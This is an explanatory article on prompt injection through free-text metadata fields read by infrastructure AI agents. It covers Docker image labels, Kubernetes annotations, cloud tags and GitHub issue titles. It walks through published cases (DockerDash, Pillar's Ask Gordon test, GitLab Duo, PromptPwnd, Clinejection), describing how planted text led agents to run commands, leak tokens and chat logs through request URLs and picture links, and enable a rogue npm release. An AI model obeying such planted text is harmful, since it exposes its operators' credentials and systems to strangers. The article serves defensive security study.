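# Prompt injection through metadata fields read by AI agents that manage infrastructure

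## Infrastructure agents and the free text in the records they read

An infrastructure agent is a language model with tools that inspects or changes computing systems such as containers, clusters, build pipelines or cloud accounts. Operations teams use these agents for work that engineers used to do by hand, such as sorting alerts, reading logs, reviewing code changes, finding the cause of an outage and sometimes applying the repair. Most of what an agent reads arrives as records, which are lists of named fields, each with a value. A metadata field is a field in a record that describes something else. Examples include a label on a container image and the title of a proposed code change.

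Many fields in the records an agent reads accept only restricted values, such as a number for a restart count or one word from a short list for a status. Others are free-text fields, which allow ordinary sentences and may be filled in by someone with no connection to the organisation that runs the agent. Prompt injection through metadata fields is the attempt to steer an agent by writing in these free-text fields. The attacker does not need access to the agent, only to something the agent will read later.

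A container is a program packaged with the files it needs, which runs apart from the other programs on the same machine. It starts from a container image, a read-only template that developers publish in an online store called a registry. Docker is a widely used tool for building images and running containers. Kubernetes runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Its basic unit is the pod, which holds one or more containers.

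### How the agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in an ordinary program. The program sends the model a block of text, called the context, which contains the operator's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the task. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, for example to list containers or run a command. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the context and sends the updated context back to the model. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a proposed design for securing agents on Kubernetes, describes the same cycle, which repeats until the agent decides that it has met its goal.

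One worked example in that paper begins with an alert about rising error rates in a checkout service. Without the safeguards that the paper builds around it, a run might go like this:

1. A monitoring system raises the alert, and the program copies it into the context.
2. The model replies with a tool call for the service's recent logs and metrics.
3. The program fetches them with the agent's own credentials and pastes the result into the context as text.
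4. The logs show a container running out of memory again and again, so the model asks for that container's record.
5. The record comes back, labels and all, and goes into the context below the logs.
6. The model asks for a restart or a higher memory limit. The program either obeys or holds the request until a human approves it.

In steps 3 and 5, the alert, the logs, and the record's numbers and label text all enter one context unsorted, and the model picks its next tool call based on all of it. Podala Narasimha points this out, and also notes that no one fixes in advance which tools the agent will call or with what arguments. Some agents also carry notes from one session to the next, so text injected in one session can still influence the agent days later.

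An agent that manages infrastructure needs to act on tool results, since it would be no help in an outage if it could not change course after reading a log. When a log reports exhausted memory, the operator wants the memory limit raised. But if a stranger has written a sentence in the same log asking for the service to be deleted, the operator does not want the agent to delete it. The problem is difficult because the agent receives both the report and the request through the same log.

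The damage depends on what happens to the model's output. k8sGPT is an open-source tool that uses a language model to diagnose Kubernetes clusters, and a companion program can apply the model's repairs automatically. According to GitLab's *GHSA-rp7v-4384-hfrp* (2026), a security advisory that classes the flaw as prompt injection, the companion program converted the model's text straight into a Deployment, the Kubernetes object that sets which containers should run, without properly checking the result against the original Deployment. The advisory names no metadata field, so it isn't evidence about labels or annotations in particular, but it shows that a model's text can change a running system without proper checks.

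### Indirect prompt injection and the comparison with SQL injection

Indirect prompt injection is steering a model with text placed in material it reads while working for someone else. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model. David C gives an example of the indirect kind in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job, and the candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The line may decide the outcome even though the candidate never accesses the recruiter's system. With an infrastructure agent, the engineer corresponds to the recruiter and a container record to the CV.

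The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and a poorly written web application builds its query by joining its own code to whatever a visitor typed into a search box. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the search term and start a new command, which the database then runs. A March 2026 post from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which oversees Kubernetes, calls prompt injection the language-model equivalent of this attack. In both cases, a developer joins trusted instructions to untrusted text, and the text ends up doing more than the developer intended.

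Programmers largely solved SQL injection with parameterised queries. The application first sends the database a query with a blank where the visitor's search term belongs. The database parses this query, which settles what is command and what is value, and only then puts the visitor's text in the blank. The text remains a search term whatever punctuation it contains, because no later step looks for commands in it.

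David C argues that language models have no counterpart to that parser. A model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It has no separate grammars for the operator's instructions and the contents of a label. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, mark which parts of a prompt are data, or try to detect suspicious passages, but David C argues that these methods all impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that there is "a good chance" that no one will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

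That is a judgement about how current models work, not a proof, and it doesn't rule out methods that make attacks rarer. The two posts also disagree less than the headline suggests. CNCF adds that the checks must differ from those for an ordinary programming interface, since the input is natural language and the model's behaviour is probabilistic. The posts differ in what they lead a reader to look for next. Someone who takes the SQL comparison literally will expect a complete fix to exist, and may think they already have one.

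Infrastructure records make it easy to mistake formatting for protection against prompt injection. They usually come in JSON or YAML, whose parsers enforce strict punctuation and keep a description inside its quotation marks however strange its wording. But the program then turns the record back into text, and the model receives both the quotation marks and the description as tokens. A typed schema (a machine-checked statement of which fields a record has and what kind of value each may hold) doesn't necessarily prevent injection either. If the schema allows any string as a description, a hostile sentence passes the check.

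David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the confused deputy problem, in which someone with low privileges tricks a program with high privileges into acting for them. For example, a stranger who cannot restart a company's checkout service could trick the company's agent into restarting it. Conventional confused deputies can be fixed, but David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" and so advises designers to plan for successful attacks.

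### A sample container record

The invented, harmless record below resembles what an agent might receive after asking about one container. A note beside each field describes the kind of value the field allows.

```yaml
id: 9c1f04be72aa                  # restricted string: hexadecimal digits
name: invoice-worker              # restricted string: no spaces
image: registry.example.com/billing/invoice-worker:2.4.1
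                                  # restricted string: no spaces
status: running                   # enumerated type
restart_policy: on-failure        # enumerated type
restart_count: 3                  # number
memory_limit_mb: 512              # number
labels:
  com.example.version: "2.4.1"    # free text
  com.example.description: "Produces monthly invoices. Ask the
    billing team before changing the memory limit."   # free text
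```

An enumerated type allows only values from a fixed list. A container's status, for example, can be running, paused, exited or one of a few other words. An attacker can only choose among the few words the software's developers picked, and a numeric field can't hold words at all. Restricted strings fall between enumerated types and free text. Their rules limit the length or the allowed characters and usually forbid spaces, but most still allow a few words joined by hyphens.

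The image field combines several names in one string. According to Docker, an image reference may contain the registry's host and port, a namespace that usually stands for a user or organisation, the repository, and a tag that identifies a version, in that order. In the sample, the host is registry.example.com, the namespace is billing, the repository is invoice-worker and the tag is 2.4.1.

The version label is the easiest of these fields to misread because it contains the same characters as the image tag, and a person skimming the record would take both for version numbers. The kind of a field depends on what its rules allow, not on its current value, and the next build of this image could put a paragraph in the version label.

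The instruction in the description is reasonable. Its author wanted the next engineer to talk to the billing team before changing the memory limit, and an agent that ignored the request would be a worse agent. An operator therefore would not want the model to disregard every instruction in a label. It matters who wrote the instruction, but the record does not show this. The image's builder may have written the description, or the person who started the container may have added it later.

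### Real fields, their rules and their writers

Kubernetes has two contrasting kinds of metadata. One kind, labels, lets software find objects, as when a service locates its pods by matching their labels. Kubernetes' *Labels and Selectors* limits a label value to 63 characters, which can only be letters, digits, hyphens, underscores or dots, so the value cannot contain spaces. Unless it is empty, it must also begin and end with a letter or digit.

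Annotations hold metadata that no one needs to search by. Their keys follow the same strict syntax as label keys, but Kubernetes' *Annotations* places no limit on the characters in a value. The only limit on values is the total size of an object's annotations, 256 KiB, which is enough for about 40,000 words of English. The suggested uses include build information, contact details for the people responsible, and directives from users that modify how software behaves, so annotations are a recognised place for instructions to machines. Until recently, the programs that read annotations looked for particular keys and ignored the rest, but a language model reads all the text it is given.

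Docker labels are less restricted than Kubernetes labels. A Docker label value can be any string, including a whole JSON or XML document, and the documentation states no maximum length. Docker does not interpret the contents. The recommended format for label keys is only a guideline, which Docker does not currently enforce. An engineer who assumes that image labels are short codes without spaces, as in Kubernetes, would miss that they can hold injected instructions.

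Kubernetes and Docker labels also differ in who writes them. A Kubernetes label normally comes from the team that deploys the object or from the cluster's own components. A Docker image's labels are set by whoever builds it, and most Docker users run images that other organisations built. Image labels are fixed, so removing one means rebuilding the image. Whoever starts a container can override or add labels for that container, so the record an agent reads can mix text from an outside publisher with text from the operator's own staff.

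Image tags, unlike image labels, have a tightly restricted format. The grammar that Docker treats as canonical, published on the Go package documentation site pkg.go.dev, requires a tag to start with a letter, digit or underscore. Up to 127 more letters, digits, underscores, dots or hyphens can follow. The Open Container Initiative (OCI), which sets common standards for containers, also limits tags to 128 characters in its registry specification.

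Cloud providers let customers attach short notes to the machines, disks and databases they rent, under rules that vary by provider. Amazon and Microsoft call these notes tags and allow ordinary phrases in them. Google Cloud's nearest equivalent, called a label, is about as strict as a Kubernetes label.

Most developers keep the history of their code in Git, which attaches a message to every saved change, or commit, and lets developers work on separate lines of history called branches. Git's manual recommends, as a matter of style, starting a commit message with a summary of no more than 50 characters. Branch names, however, must follow rules that Git enforces. Sites such as GitHub add pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project, and issues, which are bug reports or requests. Pull requests and issues both have titles.

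The last rows of the table cover telemetry, which is the logs, metrics and request traces that a running system records about itself. Web servers routinely log the User-Agent, a line that a browser or other program sends to identify itself to a website.

| Field | Length and character rules | Who normally writes it | Public demonstration against an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes label value | Up to 63 characters; letters, digits, hyphens, underscores, dots; no spaces | The deploying team; cluster components | None found |
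| Kubernetes annotation value | Any string; 256 KiB for all annotations on an object | The deploying team; deployment tools; authors of third-party configuration | None found |
| Container image tag | Up to 128 characters; letters, digits, underscores, dots, hyphens; no spaces | Whoever publishes the image | None found |
| Docker image label value | Any string; no stated maximum | The image's builder, often another organisation | Yes, against Docker's own assistant |
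| Amazon resource tag value | Up to 256 characters; spaces and common punctuation allowed | Staff or software with permission to tag | Yes, against a cloud security assistant |
| Microsoft Azure tag value | Up to 256 characters; ordinary phrases allowed | Staff or software with permission to tag | None found |
| Google Cloud label value | Up to 63 characters; lowercase letters, digits, hyphens, underscores; no spaces | Staff or software with permission to label | None found |
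| Git commit message | Ordinary sentences over many lines; no fixed maximum | The author of the change, including outside contributors | Less documented than titles |
| Git branch name | No spaces, control characters or certain punctuation, such as colons and question marks | The author of the change, including outside contributors | Less documented than titles |
| Pull request or issue title | One line of ordinary text; up to 256 characters on GitHub | On a public project, anyone with an account | Yes, against coding agents |
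| HTTP User-Agent | Product names, with comments in parentheses; the HTTP standard sets no maximum, though servers usually do | Whoever sends the request | Yes, against a cloud provider's assistant |
| Application log message | Whatever the application prints | The application's developers, and anyone whose input it repeats | Yes, against an agent reading pod logs |

The column of writers needs care because the account that stores a value can belong to someone other than the person who chose its words. This is clearest in log messages, which the operator's application writes under the operator's account. Error messages commonly repeat the input that caused the error, so an ordinary visitor who can make the application fail may get a sentence of their own into its logs without special access. The logs row is based on an advisory in GitLab's database, which describes a test on a live cluster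 where text in pod logs led an agent to expose an operator's access token.

It helps to call a field's content an untrusted value whenever someone outside the operator's control could have written it, whichever system delivered it. Whether the same field is trusted can vary between projects. An issue title in a private project with five developers is as trustworthy as those developers, but in a public project anyone could have written it.

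Outsiders cannot normally edit cloud tags, but an intruder who has already broken into part of a company's cloud could use them for prompt injection. Orca Security, which sells cloud security software, describes a scenario in which an intruder breaks into an exposed pod and finds nothing of value within reach, except that the pod has permission to edit the tags on the company's virtual machines. Companies often use those tags to record which team owns a machine. The intruder writes instructions into a tag and waits for a security engineer's AI assistant to read it. Orca calls this AI-induced lateral movement, after the usual term for an intruder's progress from one system to the next.

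Orca tested the idea by installing Prowler, an open-source tool that checks cloud accounts for security problems, and letting it read the virtual machines in a demonstration account. The researchers put text into a tag on one machine, ran a scan and then questioned Prowler's built-in assistant, Lighthouse AI. The first text aimed only to change the style of the assistant's replies, and Orca reports that it worked. Other texts aimed to make the assistant list its tools and run a harmless lookup. Another aimed to make it recommend a link chosen by the attacker, who could then use the assistant to deceive the engineer even if it never ran a tool.

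Orca's demonstration shows that the route exists, but Orca gives no count of trials, so there is no attack success rate (the share of trials in which the agent did what the injected text was meant to make it do). The company also controlled the account, the tag and the questions. Orca says that making an assistant print odd text is not frightening, and that the danger lies in agents that can act on outside systems. Its suggested precautions include keeping user-written text from the model and checking structured fields against a strict pattern.

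No one appears to have published a comparable test with Kubernetes annotations. Podala Narasimha lists them as a route for injection, with the example of an annotation crafted to make an agent delete or reconfigure a workload, but the paper evaluates its design by argument and reports no measured attacks. Annotations may still be unsafe, since they can hold far more text than an Amazon tag and reach the model in the same way, as part of a tool's result. Researchers probably began with fields that strangers can write to directly, such as issue titles, because writing an annotation usually takes some permission on the cluster. Outsiders can still get annotations onto a cluster without that permission, because a team that installs a third-party package of Kubernetes configuration also installs whatever annotations its author put there.

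## Container image labels and registry descriptions

Container images, like third-party Kubernetes packages, bring outside text onto an operator's machines. Two security companies have reported using such text to steer Docker's assistant, Ask Gordon. Noma Security put its instructions in an image label, while Pillar Security used the description of a repository on Docker Hub, Docker's public registry. Docker fixed both flaws in one release in November 2025.

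Ask Gordon is an AI assistant included with Docker Desktop, an application for running containers on a developer's own computer, and with Docker's command-line interface (CLI). Users ask questions in plain English, and the assistant calls tools to answer them. Docker's *Built-in tools in Gordon*, a reference page for an early version, lists tools for inspecting an image, reading build logs, fetching a web page and executing shell commands. Users could add others through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. The MCP Gateway passes requests between the assistant and the MCP tools.

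### DockerDash: from a label to a command

Noma published its finding in February 2026 under the name DockerDash. The Hacker News (2026), which quotes Noma's head of security research, Sasi Levi, describes the attack in five steps. They are listed below, along with the check that was missing at each step.

1. The attacker writes instructions into a label, builds the image and publishes it. Docker accepts any string as a label value, so the text passes.
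2. A user asks Ask Gordon about the image, and the assistant reads all its labels. Nothing separates the publisher's words from the user's request.
3. The model treats the label's text as a task and sends a request to the MCP Gateway. No check compares this request with the question the user asked.
4. The gateway handles the request as if it came from a trusted source and calls the tool. It does not ask the user to confirm.
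5. The tool runs the command with the user's own Docker privileges. No narrower set of permissions applies to work that began with a stranger's text.

Asking an assistant about the image is enough to trigger the injection, even if the user never starts a container from it. This is a problem for careful engineers, who might well ask about an unfamiliar image before deciding whether to run it.

Levi describes every stage as having "zero validation". SecurityWeek's *DockerDash Flaw in Docker AI Assistant Leads to RCE, Data Theft* reports Noma's diagnosis that the assistant treated all image metadata as safe background information, the gateway treated the assistant's requests as authorised by the user, and the tools gave a broad view of the system.

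Noma objects that the gateway cannot distinguish a descriptive label from an authorised instruction. But such a gateway receives only the tool call, and a call to list containers looks the same whether the user or a label prompted it. A stricter format check would not have stopped the call. To stop it, the gateway would have needed either a record of whose text led to it or the user's decision on whether to allow it.

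A later flaw in a related Docker product was an ordinary validation failure. According to Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026), the plugin used the text of one particular image label to prepare an argument for a system call without checking it properly. An attacker who persuaded someone to refer to a malicious image could run code on the host machine as root, the account with full control.

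That attack also began with an image label, but it did not depend on a model misreading a sentence. The plugin expected a specific kind of value, so its developers could write a rule to reject anything else, and Docker has issued an update. Such a rule could not have stopped DockerDash, because image labels in general are free text.

### Why the same label led to different outcomes

Noma reports that with the CLI and in cloud systems, the label could lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands of their choosing on someone else's machine. The assistant could use tools that ran Docker commands with the user's Docker permissions.

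According to Noma, the assistant in Docker Desktop had read-only permissions and could not execute commands. The same kind of label could still make it collect information. The Hacker News reports that this could include details of the installed tools and containers, Docker's configuration, the directories that containers share with the host, and the network layout. Infosecurity Magazine's *DockerDash Exposes AI Supply Chain Weakness In Docker's Ask Gordon* also lists environment variables, which are settings passed to a program when it starts. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in them.

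To steal a password the assistant has read, an attacker still needs a way to send it out. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an attacker could have the assistant embed the collected data in outbound requests. A read-only rule is a poor defence against this because it stops the assistant from changing containers or files, while a request to an outside server changes nothing on the user's machine, even when the requested address contains the user's data. Cloud Native Now's *Noma Security Identifies Security Flaw in Docker AI Assistant* also reports that the restriction did not prevent disclosure.

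Noma reported that Docker Desktop, unlike the CLI, could only read, but Docker's reference page describes one set of tools for both. These include tools that remove volumes (the storage that containers use to keep data) and execute shell commands, and users can switch individual tools on or off. The page may describe a different version from the one Noma tested, so it doesn't refute Noma's account. An operator with an old installation would still do better to check which tools are enabled than to assume that Docker Desktop could only read.

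### A repository description that redirected the assistant

Pillar's attack used a repository description on Docker Hub and needed no label or local image. *Ask Gordon, Meet the Attacker* (Cohen, 2025) reports a test in which a user asked the assistant to describe a repository whose description field contained a short pointer to an outside web address. The assistant fetched the page at that address and followed the further instructions on it.

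The assistant then called the tools that list builds and show build logs, combined their output with the chat history, and sent everything to an outside server in the URL of a web request. The researchers recorded the request, which contained the full chat logs along with build identifiers and statuses. This all took seconds, and the assistant didn't ask for permission or show a warning.

The chat history may have been the most sensitive part. A build status is rarely secret, but someone debugging a container may have pasted configuration or an error message into the same conversation. A short limit on the length of descriptions would have offered little protection, because the field only had to hold a pointer to the detailed instructions on another site.

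Cohen traces the flaw to outside text that entered the prompt with no record of its origin and had the same authority as the system's own instructions. The post connects this with the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's term for an agent that can access private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Ask Gordon had all three capabilities. The term also fits Noma's findings in Docker Desktop, where read-only permission did not remove any of them.

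If Docker had limited the assistant to an approved list of web domains, the malicious description would still have reached the model, because it was on Docker Hub itself. Pillar argues in its post that the attack would therefore have succeeded. But the attack that Pillar carried out also fetched a page from an outside address and sent the data to an outside server, and a list that left out those addresses would have blocked both requests. Pillar's argument applies mainly to approving a site as a source of text, which is a separate decision from approving it as a destination for data.

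### Context, format and salience

Pillar explains why its text worked with a framework of its own, which asks how well an injected instruction meets three conditions:

- **Context** is how well the instruction fits the agent's current task and tools. The user had asked for a description of the repository, so reading the description field was part of the job.
- **Format** is how closely the text resembles the content that the system expects to process. Pillar's text looked like harmless metadata.
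- **Salience** is whether the position and phrasing of the instruction make the agent likely to notice it and give it weight. Pillar's text asked for something that the assistant did routinely, which was to fetch more information.

This is a plausible account of one success. It also suggests why a filter that looks for strange or threatening language might miss such text, since an instruction that suits the task tends to resemble an honest description. For example, it is normal for a description to send readers to another page for documentation.

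Cohen also calls the framework predictive, saying that text which meets the three conditions is far more likely to succeed, but the post gives no figures for this. One success is not enough to establish which condition mattered, or whether text that met none of them would have worked as well. The conditions also overlap when Pillar applies them. Pillar's evidence for salience is that the instruction matched the assistant's workflow and tools, which is nearly its definition of context.

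To test the framework properly, researchers would rate varied texts on each condition before trying them, run each text many times, and compare the attack success rates. Without ratings made in advance, the framework can fit any result, because researchers can always decide afterwards that a failed text was not salient enough. For now it is a useful checklist for reviewing an agent, but not a reliable way to estimate the risk from a particular description.

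Pillar also uses the framework to find places where Docker could have interrupted the attack. The assistant could refuse to follow web addresses in metadata, treat metadata as display-only, or require explicit approval before outside text leads to a tool call. However, the user had asked for a summary of the description, and the model could not write one if the software showed the description to the user without passing it to the model.

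### What the two demonstrations establish

Noma and Pillar both sell products for securing AI systems, and each demonstrated a flaw it had found itself. Docker confirmed Noma's report and changed the product, which makes the basic findings hard to dismiss. Neither demonstration includes an attack success rate, so a reader cannot tell whether the assistant followed the injected text nearly every time or only occasionally.

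Cohen puts the severity at about 8.6 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and Noma rates DockerDash as critical. These ratings mostly reflect how bad a successful attack would be, and don't measure how often one would succeed.

Neither company reported that criminals had used the attack it described. The Hacker News presents DockerDash as a hypothetical scenario, and the data in Pillar's test went to a server the researchers had set up to record it. The lack of reported exploitation is mildly reassuring, but a theft like the one in Pillar's test would be easy to miss because the user could still receive the summary they asked for.

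### Docker's fixes

Noma reported DockerDash to Docker on 17 September 2025, and Docker confirmed it on 13 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Docker fixed both Noma's and Pillar's findings in Docker Desktop 4.50.0, released on 6 November. Pillar published its post on 18 December, and Noma published in February 2026.

Docker describes the changes in two lines of its 4.50.0 release notes, both listed under bug fixes and enhancements. Ask Gordon no longer displays images from URLs provided by the user, and it asks for confirmation before running any built-in tool or any MCP tool the user has added. Neither line mentions prompt injection or either security company. The 4.50.0 entry has no security heading, although the entry for the previous release does, so an administrator who reads only the security items would have had no reason to hurry this update.

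That administrator also could not have found the flaw Pillar reported in the public CVE catalogue, which many organisations use to track vulnerabilities. Cohen explains that the flaw received no CVE number because Ask Gordon was still a beta feature.

SecurityWeek reported that Ask Gordon now blocks data theft through "image tag injection", which a Docker user could easily take to mean the tag that identifies a container image's version. The phrase probably refers to the HTML tag that puts a picture on a web page, since the release notes mention pictures that the assistant displays in its replies. Neither company's attack used a container tag.

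A displayed picture can leak data because the application has to request it from a server. If injected text leads the model to write a picture link with private data in the address, the application sends that data when it tries to load the picture, without the user clicking anything. Docker needed two fixes because loading a picture is not a tool call, so a confirmation step for tools would not have caught it, and blocking pictures would not have stopped a tool from running a command.

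Neither change stops the model from reading a hostile label or description, or from being influenced by it. Injected text could still distort the assistant's summary of an image, for example by making it recommend something unsafe. The confirmation step lets the user stop a tool call, but its effectiveness depends on how well people use it, as with any defence that relies on approval.

Docker has since made the assistant more powerful. Docker's *Gordon (Beta)* (2026) announced a version in February with access to the user's shell and files, and Docker's *Meet Gordon* (2026) announced its general release in May. The May announcement says that every action requires the user's explicit approval. According to Docker's *Gordon's permission model*, however, shell commands, file changes and internet requests need approval by default, but reading files does not, even outside the user's working directory.

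So private data can still enter the model's context without the user's approval, and the user's main chance to stop it from leaving is to refuse an internet request or a shell command. Users can weaken that protection by approving a tool for the rest of a session or by turning off permission checks. In Docker's example of session approval, a user approves a command that lists containers, and the assistant then deletes the stopped ones without asking again.

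## Commit messages, pull request titles and issue titles

Ask Gordon reads a stranger's text only after its user asks a question, but many agents on code-hosting sites start automatically. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, can set an agent to run whenever someone opens an issue or a pull request. The agent then reads that person's text while it holds the project's credentials, and nobody may be watching.

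### From a new issue to a running agent

Maintainers who use GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, write a workflow, a file in the repository that names an event and the jobs to run when it happens. Most workflows test code or release new versions, which programmers call CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery). GitLab, a competing site, has pipelines that do the same. GitHub runs the jobs on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. According to Microsoft (2026), a runner may receive the repository's contents, the details of the issue or pull request, a GitHub access token, cloud credentials and tokens for publishing packages. This access was less of a worry when every job was a fixed script, but some jobs now start an agent that sorts new issues or reviews code.

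The outsider's text usually reaches the agent through a template. As Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, explain, GitHub describes each event in a record with fields such as the issue's title and body. The author of a workflow can put a placeholder for any of these fields in the file, and GitHub fills it in when the workflow runs. This invented fragment does so with an issue title:

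```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
jobs:
  label:
    steps:
      - uses: example/label-agent
        with:
          prompt: |
            Choose a label for this issue.
            Title: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
```

The agent receives two lines of plain text, the first from a maintainer and the second from whoever opened the issue.

In an event-triggered workflow, opening an issue starts the agent, so the attacker chooses both the text and when the agent reads it. *Comment and Control* (Guan, 2026) contrasts this with the usual kind of indirect prompt injection, which takes effect only when someone asks a model to read the text.

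Two default settings limit this. In *PromptPwnd*, a December 2025 post for the security company Aikido, Daelman reports that Anthropic's Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex Action normally run only when the person who triggers them has write permission on the repository. Maintainers can turn that check off, and they have a reason to if they want help with bug reports from people without write permission. GitHub also withholds a project's secrets by default when a pull request comes from a fork, a copy of the repository that someone else controls. Some projects override that default, and it doesn't cover issues.

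An outsider can influence a workflow even if its agent has no powerful tools. Wang and colleagues describe a workflow in OpenAI's public Codex repository that gave an agent the title and body of each new issue and asked it for suitable labels. A separate script then applied those labels, so anyone who could sway the agent's answer could influence the script. The worst result there might be a wrong label, but other workflows pass a model's answer to scripts that can do more than apply labels.

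To find out how common such routes are, Wang and colleagues built a program that traces event fields through workflow files and ran it on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It flagged 519 possible flaws, and the researchers confirmed 496 as exploitable under their assumptions about the attacker, about one for every 27 workflows. The program doesn't run the agents, so this is closer to a count of open routes than to an attack success rate. The researchers prioritized reporting 187 previously unknown flaws. When they wrote the paper, they had received 26 replies from maintainers, who had accepted or fixed 24 cases.

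One in 27 is a small share, but the total is large. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) searched GitHub and found roughly 30,300 workflow files that referred to Claude Code Action in September 2026.

### GitLab Duo

The earliest of the main public cases, an attack on GitLab Duo, still needed a user to ask the assistant something. Duo is built into GitLab and powered by Anthropic's Claude. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published in May 2025, describes hiding instructions in commit messages, source code, and the descriptions and comments of issues and merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests). Duo responded to the hidden text in all of these places because it took in the whole context of a page to give a helpful answer.

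Legit carried out one theft from start to finish, with instructions hidden in the source code of a merge request in a public project, not in a metadata field. A user then asked Duo an ordinary question about the file. Duo had the same access as that user, including to private projects, and it fetched code changes from a private project and put them in the address of a picture. When the user's browser tried to load the picture, it sent the code to the researchers' server. Ask Gordon could leak data in much the same way, through the pictures it displayed.

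Legit reported the problem to GitLab on 12 February 2025. GitLab accepted both the prompt injection and the use of pictures to leak data as security issues, and told Legit that it had fixed both. The fix Legit describes prevents data from leaking this way by stopping Duo from displaying pictures and forms that point outside gitlab.com. Legit doesn't explain what GitLab did, if anything, to make Duo less likely to follow instructions in hidden text. Legit only demonstrated the attack and reports no thefts by anyone else.

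### PromptPwnd

In Aikido's case, the agent ran without a user. The target was the workflow that sorted new issues in Google's repository for Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs on the command line. The workflow gave a Gemini model the title and body of each issue. The agent could view, edit and comment on issues, and had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests.

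Aikido tested the attack on a private copy of the repository with test credentials. Its researchers opened an issue containing hidden instructions, and the agent edited the issue to include the Gemini key and the GitHub token. In a public repository, anyone could have read them. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

Google's workflow stored the issue's title and body in environment variables, a standard precaution that prevents a shell from running the text as a command. Daelman points out that this does nothing against prompt injection, because the model still reads the text.

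Daelman sensibly advises maintainers to keep untrusted text out of prompts, but Aikido's own tests show that this isn't enough. When maintainers let people without write permission trigger Claude Code Action, Aikido could almost always get it to leak a privileged GitHub token, even if the workflow pasted nothing into the prompt. The agent read the issue using its own tools.

Daelman also reports that the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. Outsiders can't check that count because Aikido, which sells a scanner for such flaws, names only Google, but the Google finding doesn't depend on the count.

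### Clinejection and the Cline release

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool with more than five million installs by its own count. According to its *Postmortem* (2026), Cline added a workflow on 21 December 2025 that used Claude to sort incoming issues. Any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, and Claude could run shell commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that the workflow pasted the issue's title directly into the prompt (*Clinejection*, 2026).

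The agent could read the repository and write to issues, and the only secret it could access directly was an Anthropic API key. But GitHub workflows in the same repository can share a cache, which saves them from downloading the same files again. Cline's nightly release workflow held the tokens for publishing Cline to three public stores, and it loaded files from that cache. Someone who ran code in the issue-sorting job could plant files that the release job would later load. A reviewer who checked only the issue-sorting job's permissions would have missed this route to the release job.

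Khan tested the first step in a copy of the repository. The title contained an instruction to install a package, and Claude installed it in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many attempts there were. Like Pillar's repository description, the title only had to point to material stored elsewhere.

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach the company three more times without success. Khan published it on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its publishing tokens. Two days later, it told Khan that it had revoked all the old ones. However, the exposed token for npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages, was still active because someone had deleted the wrong one. Cline had checked an npm page that showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one.

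On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program itself was identical to the previous release, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that the user hadn't asked for. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. The Hacker News reports that Cline's code editor extensions were unaffected, and that Cline has changed how it proves its identity to npm when publishing.

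Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that the security company StepSecurity put the number of downloads at roughly 4,000, and that Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Some of the downloads may have come from automated systems, which also install packages. Unlike the demonstrations, though, this attack gave real users software they had not chosen, and the same access could have been used to install something much more harmful.

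### How closely the evidence ties the issue title to the release

Cline confirms that its workflow had a prompt injection flaw that could expose its publishing tokens, and that a third party published version 2.3.0 with a token Cline had failed to revoke. Its post-mortem describes how an attacker could have gone from exploiting the flaw to publishing a release, without confirming that anyone did. Khan had seen odd failures in the nightly release workflow between 31 January and 3 February, of the kind cache tampering would cause, but wrote that it was unclear whether the intruder had come in through the issue-sorting agent.

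*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) provides the best evidence for the missing link. Michael Bargury searched GH Archive, an independent record of public activity on GitHub, and recovered a deleted issue from Cline's repository. An account with a name made to resemble GitHub's automation had opened the issue on 28 January. The title contained an instruction for Claude to install a package from the account's own copy of Cline. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to something innocuous, so a maintainer who opened it afterwards would not have seen the text that the agent read.

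The attacker could not have learned of the flaw from Khan's post, because the issue appeared 12 days before it. Bargury thinks the attacker found the flaw in Khan's test repository, which had been public. Bargury attributes the release to this account with high confidence and suspects the attacker was a bug hunter showing off, because the payload was harmless.

A stranger tried to steer Cline's agent through an issue title, and someone later used a token that this route could have exposed. The injection is most likely how the attacker got the token, since it would be quite a coincidence if the two events were unrelated. But neither Bargury nor Khan has published a log of the theft, or proof that the person who opened the issue also published the package. The AI Incident Database also lists the actor as having "reportedly" exploited the workflow. The token still worked on 17 February because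 revocation had failed.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026 Guan published attacks on three agents. Guan found the first alone and worked on the others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. In each demonstration the stolen credentials were posted on GitHub, in a comment or a code change, so the attacker needed no server to receive them.

| Agent | Field with the injected text | What starts the agent | What the demonstration leaked | Vendor's response |
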